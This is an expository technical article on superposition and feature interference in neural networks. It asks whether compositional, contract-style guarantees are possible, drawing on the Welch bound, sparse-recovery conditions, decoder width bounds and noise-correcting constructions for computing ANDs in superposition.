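# Superposition, feature interference and part-by-part guarantees for neural networks

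## What superposition is and what a part-by-part guarantee needs

Superposition means storing more features in a neural network layer than the layer has dimensions. A network computes in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. The number of dimensions is the length of that list. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is French". When features outnumber dimensions, some of them must lie along overlapping directions, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of the others. This effect is called interference. It makes networks harder to understand, and it may also hinder the more demanding aim of guaranteeing what a whole network will do by proving something about each part and combining the proofs.

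### How engineers reason about software by parts

Software engineers have a well-tested way of joining proofs. In 1969, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if condition P holds before program Q starts, condition R will hold when it finishes. Such a statement is a contract, and contracts can be chained. If the first half of a program guarantees the condition that the second half requires, then the condition guaranteed by the second half will hold when the whole program finishes.

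Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The opening lines set the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0, which makes the equation x = r + y × q true. The loop requires that equation to be true at its start. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so the equation stays true, and the loop stops only when r is less than y. Together, the two contracts prove that the answer is correct for every pair of nonnegative whole numbers on which the program finishes, without testing any of them. Hoare also pointed out that a programmer can replace any subroutine with another that meets the same contract without changing the rest of the proof.

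Engineers specify components that run side by side and feed one another using contracts, each a pair (A, G). *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes A as the assumptions about a component's input variables and G as the guarantees about its outputs whenever those assumptions hold. When components are joined, some of their guarantees satisfy some of their neighbours' assumptions, and the outside world has to satisfy only the rest. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the resulting contract as the strongest one that the system satisfies if each component satisfies its own.

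All of this depends on components interacting only through their interfaces, where an interface is the set of values through which one part of a system affects another. Hoare's rules assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects, and Hoare warned that in a language that permits them, one would first have to prove their absence. Pointers caused a more lasting problem called aliasing, in which two names refer to the same memory cell and a change made through one name alters expressions that never mention it. O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, describes a logic that solves this with a connective meaning "and separately". The connective holds only when memory splits into two pieces with no cell in common. A proof then needs to cover only the cells that a component touches, since every other cell stays the same. This works because memory is made of discrete cells, so two names either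 share a cell or don't.

### Features in a shared vector

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has no such cells. Its layers pass information through the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the input's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from this sum through a linear map and adds its output to the sum. That output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

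Layers could still avoid interfering with each other by using different subspaces of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that attention heads, the components that move information between words, often work with only 64 or 128 dimensions each and can easily write to separate subspaces. But the stream has limited room for neurons, because a typical layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers below have 100 neurons for each dimension of the stream, and they pass information through it to another 100 per dimension above.

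The algebra of sharing is simple. In the model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out, a layer's activation vector is a weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

Here f_i is the value of feature i on the current input, and w_i is its feature direction, the vector along which the network writes that value. Suppose that every w_i has length 1. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of h with w_i, which gives

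$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle$$

The first term is the wanted value, and the rest is interference. Each overlap ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than d features some overlaps must be nonzero, though they can still be small.

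The sum includes every other active feature, regardless of which layer wrote it or why. A part that tests for French therefore gets a slightly different number when an unrelated layer records that the text mentions a dog. This is a graded form of aliasing. An overlap of 1 is equivalent to having two names for one memory cell, while an overlap of 0.05 adds a twentieth of the other feature's value to the reading. Separation logic doesn't apply to a vector in which many pairs of features overlap slightly.

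The weighted sum is a hypothesis about trained networks, and it may not fit every feature. Shi and colleagues cite work that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles. A single direction with a single value doesn't capture a circle well, although correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer can also produce one.

### The 2022 toy model

Why would training produce overlap at all, if overlap causes errors? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, answered with a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list x of n artificial features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into a shorter vector h = Wx, and the network then tries to rebuild the list:

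$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x', giving more weight to features the experimenters marked as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on sparsity. When all the features are usually present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it keeps four features in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions.

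Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case of this trade-off in full. Two features, each either 0 or 1, are present independently with probability p and must share a single dimension. If they are given opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, then ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂ exactly unless both features are present. When both are present, h is 0 and so are both outputs, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the dimension instead holds only one feature and the output for the other is always 0, the expected squared error is p. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. For features present 1% of the time, it cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

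The ReLU does the same in larger versions. If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference on the others, and a slightly negative offset removes small positive interference as well. The sparser the features, the more often this happens.

Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from these results that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the imagined larger network, every feature would have its own neuron, so clean interfaces would take almost no extra work. A contract for the real network would then be a contract for the imagined one plus a bound on the noise. However, Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over from toy models to real networks.

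The toy features above are independent of one another, so interference between them can be treated as pure noise. Real features tend to occur together, and interference between them can help the network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to compress lists of the words found in passages of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000. When the network had to compress heavily, or when training penalized large weights, it placed related words near each other, so that "December" helped to rebuild "Christmas". This improves accuracy but makes guarantees harder, because the help depends on correlations in the training data. Prieto and colleagues note that the interference lines up less well with the signal on samples with different correlations. A passage that mentions December but not Christmas gets the same push towards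 "Christmas", and the network has to rely on the ReLU and its offset to suppress it.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Interest in superposition grew out of the observation that many single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason why neurons are poor units for taking a network apart, and they find attention heads and whole layers little better.

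Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but so would a rotation of the feature directions that causes no interference. Suppose two features each have their own neuron. If both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, they become w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron now responds to either feature, and the second rises with the first feature and falls with the second, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so reading along w₁ returns the first feature's value, f₁, exactly, whatever the value of f₂. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that superposition should be defined by overlaps between feature directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged, without reference to neurons.

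The difference matters a great deal for contracts. A rotated network has good interfaces that can't be seen by looking at one neuron at a time, but the right change of coordinates would reveal them. No rotation removes the overlap between five directions in a plane. A count of polysemantic neurons, which researchers still disputed for large language models in 2026, is therefore not enough on its own to determine whether part-by-part guarantees are possible.

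### What a contract for a network part would state

Suppose an engineer wanted to write Hoare's kind of contract for the part that reads "this text is French" and acts on it. The contract would need a named input: a definition of the feature and the direction that carries it. It would need a bound on the disturbance from outside, some number ε that the interference never exceeds. And it would need a stated set X of inputs on which the bound holds. In symbols,

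$$|\langle w_i, h(x)\rangle - f_i(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The part's contract could then guarantee that its output is off by at most some δ when its readings are this accurate. If the next part's contract allows input errors of up to δ, the two contracts can be combined to cover both parts in sequence.

Even naming the input is hard. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and settled loosely on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Researchers can inspect the feature directions directly in a toy model, but they have to estimate them in a trained language model, most often with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a set of directions from the activations.

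Superposition complicates the bound on disturbance because interference on feature i depends on the values of all the other features. The contract's assumption therefore has to cover every layer that has written to the stream so far. A team that retrains one distant layer would have to check the assumption again for every part downstream. Layers can't be replaced freely, as Hoare's subroutines can, unless something limits in advance what each layer may write.

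Engineers can impose such limits if they do so before training. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (2026) reports that separately trained neural components work together because each is trained to meet a public specification. The specification had to fix both what the exchanged values mean and which values a component may receive, because good task performance alone didn't make components compatible. These two requirements roughly correspond to the named input and the set X. Language models are ordinarily trained without such a specification.

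The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of X. A worst-case guarantee holds for every allowed input, while an average-case guarantee holds only on average, or with high probability, over a stated distribution of inputs. Suppose that 100 other features are active, each with value 1 and an overlap of 0.05, positive or negative, with the direction being read. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the interference is typically about 0.5. If all the signs agree, the interference is 5, five times a full-strength signal. A worst-case bound has to allow for interference of 5 even if such an input almost never occurs.

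*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves how much the two kinds of guarantee differ in a toy model where features are either on or off and the network only has to identify which are on. With well-spread directions in d dimensions, the network identifies every possible combination correctly as long as no more than about √d features are on at once. For random combinations, it succeeds with high probability with up to order d/log n features on, where n is the total number of features.

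Their illustration with colours shows why limiting the inputs can matter so much. Red, green and blue are represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A dark red, at one third of full strength with no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no method of reading can tell them apart. If colours that contain all three ingredients are forbidden, every remaining colour has its own point. Correct reading can therefore be guaranteed, even in the worst case, for every mixture of at most two ingredients, but not for all mixtures.

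Average-case guarantees can also be combined, with limits. If each of 100 parts fails on at most 1 input in 10,000, the whole fails on at most 1 in 100. But every failure rate must be measured over the same distribution of inputs to the whole network, and it holds only while the other parts stay as they were when it was measured. The bound also doesn't cover inputs that someone chooses to cause a failure, because those aren't drawn from that distribution. The usual definition of superposition, as Prieto and colleagues state it, doesn't rule out such failures, because it requires only that a decoder recover each feature with small average error.

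A worst case over combinations of features can also be harsher than a worst case over inputs. Perhaps no text makes the network activate those 100 features together with all their signs aligned. A contract could assume this, which would shrink the bound, but someone would then have to prove the assumption for all the layers that write those features.

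## How much interference storage forces: the geometry

The overlap of 0.05 in the last example was arbitrary, and a better arrangement of feature directions might shrink it. Geometry limits how small the overlap can get, and that limit depends only on the numbers of features and dimensions. Whether the remaining overlap spoils a reading depends on how many features are active (nonzero) at once and on the method used to read them.

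### The Welch bound

Take n feature directions of length 1 in d dimensions, with n larger than d. Let μ be the size of the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring its sign. Signal engineers call μ the coherence of the set, and in 1974 Lloyd Welch published a lower bound on it:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

The right-hand side is above zero whenever n exceeds d. The bound follows from the n-by-n matrix of all the overlaps. Each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries sum to n. Because the directions occupy only d dimensions, the matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and these also sum to n. The squared entries sum to the same total as the squared eigenvalues, which is at least n²/d, the value reached when d eigenvalues all equal n/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d, spread over the n(n − 1) other entries.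 The largest squared overlap between different directions is at least the average of these.

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is about 0.030. A million features in the same space raise it only to 0.032, and it never exceeds 1/√d. This is a lower bound, and there may be no arrangement that reaches it. If the 10,000 directions are random, a typical overlap is also about 0.03, but the largest among the 50 million pairs is close to 0.18.

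The proof also shows that, in this example, each feature's squared overlaps with all the others must add up to at least 9 on average. If the overlaps are spread evenly, each feature has 9,999 overlaps of 0.03. If features instead share directions in groups of ten, with each group perpendicular to the rest, each feature has nine overlaps of 1 and no others, and the total is still 9. Training can change which features interfere with each other, but it can't push the average total below 9.

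The toy model's pentagon has a total squared overlap of 7.5, counting each pair twice, which is the minimum for five directions in a plane. But the overlaps are uneven, at 0.31 between neighbouring directions and −0.81 between the others, so the largest in magnitude is well above the Welch bound of 0.61.

### Twenty active features in a thousand dimensions

Suppose the overlaps among the 10,000 features all have size 0.03, with some positive and some negative. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and a later part of the network treats a feature as present when its reading passes 0.5. If 20 other features are active, each shifts that reading up or down by 0.03. With random signs, the total interference is typically about 0.03 × √20, or 0.13, and the part reads the feature correctly. If all 20 signs are positive, the interference is 0.60, and the part detects the feature even when it is absent.

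With random signs, a false detection requires at least 19 of the 20 to be positive, which happens about once in 50,000 readings. But 9,980 features are absent from each input, and any of them could be falsely detected, so the layer averages one false detection for every five inputs. A guarantee about all the features at once has to allow for this, which is why many of the results below depend on the logarithm of the number of features. Because of the minimum total, no arrangement of the features can bring the root-mean-square interference below 0.13, averaged over features and over random sets of 20 with random signs.

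Capping the number of active features gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on luck. If at most k features are active, an absent feature reads at most kμ, while a present one reads at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. Some threshold separates them as long as the first number is below the second, which rearranges to

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

With μ = 0.030, up to 17 features can be active at once with present and absent features still guaranteed to have separate readout ranges. With 17 active, the readout is at most 0.51 for an absent feature and at least 0.52 for a present one. With 18, the two ranges overlap.

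This inequality is a classical condition from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. The simple threshold above needed every active feature to have the same value. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) proved that the same condition is enough for values of any size if the features are read by orthogonal matching pursuit. This method finds the direction that best matches the activation vector, fits the vector as well as possible with the directions chosen so far, subtracts the fit, and repeats on what remains. The threshold argument shows why it works, with the value of the strongest active feature in place of 1. That feature's reading is larger than the reading of any absent feature, so the first choice is always an active feature. The same reasoning applies to each remainder.

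Tropp proved the same for basis pursuit, which picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the activation vector exactly. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, had already proved this bound for basis pursuit.

No condition based on coherence alone can do better. For example, three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have overlaps of −0.5, so the condition certifies only one active feature. Two active features can be ambiguous, because the first two directions at full strength add up to the third at strength −1. The colour mixtures of the previous section avoided this ambiguity because an ingredient can't be negative. A contract that limits the signs of feature values can therefore sometimes allow more active features.

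The cap also depends on other assumptions. If the activation contains noise that no feature accounts for, the condition for stable recovery by basis pursuit in *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) is (4k − 1)μ < 1, which allows only 8 active features in the example. For matching pursuit, Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen (2014) showed in *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* that the condition relaxes towards μ < 1/k when the active values fall off steeply from largest to smallest, which would allow up to 33. The cap of 17 also assumes the ideal arrangement of directions. With random directions and a worst overlap of 0.18, the original condition guarantees recovery for up to three active features.

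Coherence is a crude summary because it records only the worst pair. Tropp's alternative, cumulative coherence, is the largest total overlap that any k directions have with one other direction. In one of Tropp's examples, directions form a chain in which overlaps shrink fivefold with every step. The largest overlap is 0.2, which guarantees recovery of only two active features. But each direction's overlaps with all the others total less than 0.5, which guarantees recovery of any finite number. A crowded layer can't keep its totals this low. If a feature's squared overlaps total 9, its overlaps must total at least 9, because no overlap exceeds 1.

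### Linear and ReLU decoders

A decoder is any procedure that recovers feature values from an activation vector. The simplest kind is a linear decoder, which multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds an offset. The earlier example of two features sharing one dimension, with h = f₁ − f₂, shows the weakness of linear decoders. Shi and colleagues score decoders on this example by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the feature's average scores 0.

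The best linear decoder scores exactly 1/2, however rare the features are. Half of the variation in h comes from the other feature, and a linear decoder can't ignore negative values of h while responding to positive ones. A ReLU can, and for features present with probability p it scores 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 when p is 1% and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. This assumes that feature values are never negative, that the features seldom occur together, and that only the average error counts.

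The ceiling of 1/2 is a special case of a general limit. Shi and colleagues show that when n features stored in d dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear decoder leaves at least (n − d)/n of their total variance unexplained, however sparse the features are. Its average R² is therefore at most d/n, which is one half for two features in one dimension and one tenth for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

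This is consistent with the earlier example, in which dot products and a threshold detected features almost perfectly, because the two results measure error differently. If 20 of the 10,000 features are active at a time, each is present on about one input in 500. On the other 499, the right answer is 0 but the dot product is typically about 0.13 or −0.13. These errors seldom reach the threshold of 0.5, but their variance is nine times that of the feature itself, so R² is very poor. A ReLU with a suitable negative offset removes most of them. A poor score from a linear decoder therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing from the layer.

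### Reading every combination with one linear map

Average scores can't establish a worst-case guarantee. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how wide a layer must be to provide one. They allowed any k features to be active with values between −1 and 1, and required one fixed linear map to read all n features with an error below ε. For constant ε, a width of order k² log n is enough, and the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). The required width therefore grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features but only logarithmically with the total number. For a fixed k, a layer can store a number of linearly readable features that is exponential in its width.

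The upper bound comes from keeping every overlap below ε/k, so that any k of them add up to at most ε. Random directions achieve this once the width is of order k² log n/ε².

The lower bound is harder, because a network can read a feature along a different direction from the one in which it was written. Garg and colleagues give the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose written directions overlap. The network can still read "cat" perfectly if it does so along a direction perpendicular to the one that carries "happy". They also construct layers in which all the written directions nearly coincide and every feature remains readable. Each reading direction must have little overlap with the other features' written directions. Measuring the overlap among written directions, as studies of large language models do, is therefore not conclusive by itself.

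Even with this freedom, the required width still grows quadratically with k. Garg and colleagues put the overlaps between reading and written directions into a matrix, whose rank can't exceed the width of the layer. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a large matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if the layer is too narrow, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. By a counting argument, some feature then has at least 2k others interfering with it by more than ε/k, and at least k of those push its reading the same way. Switching on those k features produces an error above ε. This is the aligned case from the worked example, constructed deliberately, and an attacker would look for it too.

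The bound still holds with a ReLU. Suppose features are either on or off, and a ReLU with an offset detects each one correctly in every combination of up to k features. The ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so the linear map beneath it must already give each feature a higher reading in every "on" case than in any "off" case. Garg and colleagues prove that this ordering alone requires nearly quadratic width. The ReLU's success with two rare features is consistent with this result because it concerned the average accuracy of values.

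The cost falls sharply if the guarantee only has to hold with high probability. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features first and then draws the feature directions at random. A linear decoder reads every feature to within ε, with failure probability at most δ, once the width reaches

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

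if there is no other noise. This grows in proportion to k instead of k². For 10,000 features, 20 of them active, an error limit of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula asks for about 2,300 dimensions. The random recipe for every combination, with a 1% chance that the draw of directions is unsuitable, asks for about 74,000. It would be cheaper to give each feature its own dimension. With a million features the recipe begins to pay, at about 103,000 dimensions. Both figures come from proofs that certify a sufficient width, so narrower layers may also work.

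Vompa's probability is over the random draw of the directions, whereas a trained network has one fixed set of directions, shaped by the data. The guarantee also does not cover active features chosen after seeing the directions. Vompa acknowledges that the link to language models is speculative. The accompanying simulations ran 40,000 trials per setting and agreed well with a refined version of the theory when failures were rare. However, they could only check failure rates down to 0.25%, and many safety arguments would need far lower rates.

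### Sparse optimisation

Basis pursuit does much better than any linear map because it adapts to the active features by solving a new problem for each input. It can exactly recover every combination of k active features with a width of order k log(n/k). This is a worst-case result, as is the nearly quadratic bound, so the saving comes from the decoder.

The extra condition is that every small group of feature directions must be almost perpendicular, so that combining them roughly preserves lengths. This property is called restricted isometry. Random directions have it with high probability when the layer is wide enough, but checking it directly for a trained layer is impractical. The worked example has about 10⁶¹ groups of 20 features, but only 50 million pairwise overlaps. Coherence is the practical certificate because it requires only those overlaps. When features greatly outnumber dimensions,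 coherence can't fall much below 1/√d, so it certifies at most roughly √d/2 active features, and doubling that limit requires a layer four times as wide.

Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, solved millions of random problems and found that basis pursuit fails abruptly once the number of active features passes a threshold. The threshold was nearly the same for several ways of generating the directions. Donoho and Tanner left open exactly which sets of directions share it, so learned directions might not.

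The number of active features that sparse optimisation can recover has one threshold for typical combinations and a lower one for all combinations. *Average Case Recovery Analysis of Tomographic Compressive Sensing* (2012) gives approximate formulas for layers with far more features (n) than dimensions (d). The typical threshold is d/(2 ln(n/d)), and the worst-case threshold is smaller by a factor of e, about 2.7. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the thresholds are about 110 active features in the typical case and 40 in the worst case. Requiring recovery of every combination therefore lowers the threshold by a constant factor under sparse optimisation, whereas with a linear map the factor grows with the number of active features.

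Tropp states that combinations of k features are all distinguishable only if every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent. A 1,000-dimensional space has at most 1,000 linearly independent directions, so no decoder can recover every combination of more than 500 active features when their values are unrestricted.

The results cover different inputs and tolerate different errors:

| Decoder | Inputs covered | Error allowed | Result |
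|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, two features in one dimension | Independent on/off features, each present with probability p | Average squared error | R² = 1 − p/(1 − p) |
| Linear map | Every combination of k values from −1 to 1 | Below ε on every feature | Width nearly quadratic in k |
| Linear map, then ReLU | Every combination of k on/off features | No wrong detections | Width nearly quadratic in k |
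| Linear map, random directions | One set of k features, fixed in advance | Below ε, with high probability | Width of order k log n |
| Basis pursuit | Every combination of k features | None, given restricted isometry | Width of order k log(n/k) |

### What a contract can rely on

Interference alone doesn't rule out a worst-case interface. In the idealised layer with overlaps of 0.030, a part that takes dot products can have a contract that assumes at most 16 features are active, with values between −1 and 1. The error in each dot product is then at most 0.48, so a threshold of 0.5 detects on/off features correctly.

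The larger caps are available only if the next layer can run the decoder they depend on. A neuron computes one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues give this as a reason for networks to store features linearly, since the next layer can then pick one out in a single step. Matching pursuit needs a separate round for each active feature, and basis pursuit has to solve an optimisation problem. A network could spread such a procedure over several layers, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement one of this kind. The contract would then have to cover all of those layers, including any errors that build up across them.

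There is little evidence that language models decode in rounds. Vompa compared methods for recovering features from one layer of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones and measuring how much the model's prediction error rose. The error rose by 0.10 with a one-step method, 0.04 with 32 rounds of matching pursuit, and 0.13 with 16 rounds of a different iterative method. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's advantage to the steep fall-off in the model's feature values, which suits a method that removes the largest first. The comparison doesn't show that the model itself decodes in rounds.

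The cap on active features is the harder assumption to guarantee, because it must hold at every layer that writes to the residual stream and nothing in an ordinary transformer enforces it. Vompa points out that the normalisation transformers apply before each layer doesn't help, because it shrinks signal and interference by the same factor. Normalisation can also make each feature's strength depend on the other features. Four equally strong, perpendicular features make a vector twice as long as one feature does, so after normalisation each has half the strength it would have alone. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would then need an assumption about how strongly all the other features are active, as well as how many are active.

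## Whether layers can clear the noise as they compute

The limits on overlap in the previous section apply to a single reading. A deep network makes many readings in sequence, and later parts compute with values that contain errors from earlier ones.

### How errors grow from part to part

Suppose each part multiplies the error it receives by at most L and adds at most e of its own. The error is at most e after one part and Le + e after two. After n parts it is at most

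$$e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1}) = e\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply ne when L is 1. With e = 0.01 and L = 1.5, the bound after ten parts is about 1.13, which is larger than a feature of value 1. With L = 1 it is only 0.10, and with L = 0.5 it never exceeds 0.02.

Even simple computations can push L above 1. A ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two on/off features as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. If both inputs are too high by 0.01, the output can be too high by 0.02, so L is 2. If each gate also adds 0.01 of its own error, the error bound passes 10 after ten gates in sequence.

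Digital electronics avoids this growth because each logic gate restores its output to one of two standard voltages. A gate treats any voltage within a certain band as a 1, so a small error in its input has almost no effect on its output. A network can do the same with two ReLUs:

$$r(x) = 3\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1/3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2/3)]$$

This function is 0 for every x below 1/3 and 1 for every x above 2/3. Between those values its slope is 3, so it triples small errors there. The reset therefore removes the error completely if the input is within 1/3 of the right bit, with no guarantee otherwise.

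### Sharing neurons among many ANDs

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed networks that compute with overlapping features and clear the noise between steps. They require a linear map to read every feature to within ε on every allowed input, the same bound as in the contract for "this text is French".

Under a weaker requirement, linear separability, a feature's reading only has to be higher whenever the feature is on than whenever it is off. The gap can be arbitrarily small, so there may be no safe level of error. One layer can compute the AND of two separable features in the example Hänni and colleagues use to argue that it may be unable to. The example uses points in a square, with each feature on when its coordinate is positive. Both features are on exactly when the smaller coordinate is positive, and three ReLU neurons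 can compute that coordinate. But this result has no margin for error either.

The first task is to compute the AND of every pair among m on/off features, with at most s of them on at once. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. In the shared design, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has an offset of −1, so it is active only when at least two features in its subset are on. The next layer can read the AND of the features "French" and "question" by averaging all the neurons that connect to both.

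For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each connects to any given feature with probability 0.05. "French" and "question" then share about 25 neurons. If "French" is on and "question" is off, all 25 should output 0, but any that also connect to another active feature will output 1. Each other active feature connects to about 5% of the 25, so it adds about 0.05 to their average output, and the reading is only slightly off. When each input feature has its own dimension and s is fixed, the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of log m.

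### Rounding between layers

Hänni and colleagues extend the design to inputs that are themselves in superposition, so one such layer can feed another. They warn that the error may then grow exponentially, and prevent this by placing a correction layer after each AND layer.

The correction layer receives m features stored in d dimensions. Each feature has a random set of about √(d/s) neurons and a random plus or minus sign for each one. The layer reads each feature's value and adds it, with those signs, to the neurons in that feature's set. If the readings were perfect, every neuron would receive an integer, so a staircase function built from ReLUs rounds each neuron's input to the nearest integer from −2 to 2. This removes any error below 1/3.

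Rounding clears the noise only if the errors that reach each neuron add up to less than 1/3. Each neuron collects reading errors from about m/√(sd) features, and because their signs are random, their total grows only as the square root of that number. For fixed s, and ignoring logarithms, the error in each incoming reading must therefore be below the order of d^(1/4)/√m. After rounding, the neurons hold whole numbers, but the new feature directions still overlap, so readings of the output have errors of order 1/√d, regardless of how large the incoming error was within that limit.

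The chain can continue only if that outgoing error is within the tolerance of the next correction. Setting 1/√d below d^(1/4)/√m gives m below d^(3/2), so this scheme can handle up to about d^(3/2) features in d dimensions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also attributes this scale to the tolerance of the correction step.

The full theorem covers circuits with m logic gates at each step and any number of steps polynomial in m. A network of width about m^(2/3)s², ignoring logarithmic factors, can emulate such a circuit using two layers per step, provided at most s features are on at each step, including the intermediate ones. Hänni and colleagues state a guarantee for each layer that if every incoming reading is within ε_in of its correct bit, every outgoing reading is within ε_out of its correct bit.

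Like Vompa's guarantee, this one holds with high probability over a random draw. Here the weights are drawn at random, so the guarantee doesn't automatically cover inputs that someone chooses after seeing the weights. If s is constant, though, there are few enough allowed inputs that some choice of weights works for all of them. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so it is less secure than the results for a single layer.

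### Exact bits at any depth

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, designed a narrower network that makes no errors at all, but at first only for inputs with at most two active features. Its task is to compute a given list of m′ ANDs, each of two features chosen from m. Each feature has a random code, a small set of neurons that are 1 when the feature is on. When each feature appears in only a few ANDs, the network works as follows:

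1. It estimates each input feature by averaging the neurons in its code. An active feature reads 1, and an inactive one reads at most a small value of order 1/log m.
2. Each AND has its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. The network adds both inputs of the AND to that channel and subtracts 1. After a ReLU, the channel holds 1 if both inputs are on and 0 if not, apart from noise.
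3. It averages each channel, which dilutes the noise from neurons that belong to several channels.
4. It writes each result in a fresh random code for the next layer.
5. It resets every neuron to exactly 0 or 1.

The designer multiplies neighbouring matrices together in advance, leaving only square matrices as wide as the layer, so the network never holds a list with one entry per feature.

The reset takes two ReLU layers. The first computes y = ReLU(x − 1/4), and the second computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). Any value up to 1/4 becomes exactly 0, and any value of 3/4 or more becomes exactly 1. Adler and Shavit prove that a wide enough layer keeps the noise within these limits, so none of it reaches the next layer or builds up with depth.

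Features that appear in many ANDs need different treatment because they would send noise into too many channels. Each gets a single code that doesn't depend on which ANDs it feeds, and the network reads an AND from the neurons that two codes share, much as in the design of Hänni and colleagues. Features that appear in more than √m′ ANDs are the hardest case. Two of them active together would fill one part of the network with false signals, so a dedicated neuron detects the pair and shuts that part down, while another part computes their AND.

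The whole construction needs a width of order √m′ log m′. A random draw of codes could fail, but the designer can test every pair of active inputs and redraw the codes if any pair gives a wrong answer. With 10,000 features, that takes about 50 million tests per layer. The guarantee is worst-case because the finished network is correct on every allowed input.

To allow up to v active features, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network and split the features among them at random, so that each active pair appears without the others in some copy. This multiplies the width by a factor of order v2^v log m. For 20 active features, v2^v is about 21 million, whereas the s² in the theorem of Hänni and colleagues is 400. The network of Hänni and colleagues is wider when few features are active, but its width grows much more slowly as that number increases.

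### Why computing costs more than storing

Although a layer can store exponentially many sparse features, Adler and Shavit prove that it can't compute anywhere near that many new ones.

They argue by counting functions. A network that can output a list of m′ ANDs in any order, depending on how its parameters are set, can compute m′! different functions, each of which needs different parameter settings. Almost all of these functions therefore need at least log₂(m′!) bits of parameters, which is of order m′ log m′. For a million ANDs this is about 18.5 million bits, and a square matrix of 8-bit numbers must be at least 1,500 wide to hold them. In general, if each parameter has a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, its width must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Their construction comes within a factor of √(log m′) of this limit.

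Storing features is easy because almost any set of random directions works, whatever the features are. To compute new features, the weights must also specify which inputs feed which outputs, and an n × n matrix has only n² entries. A layer of width n can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features of this kind.

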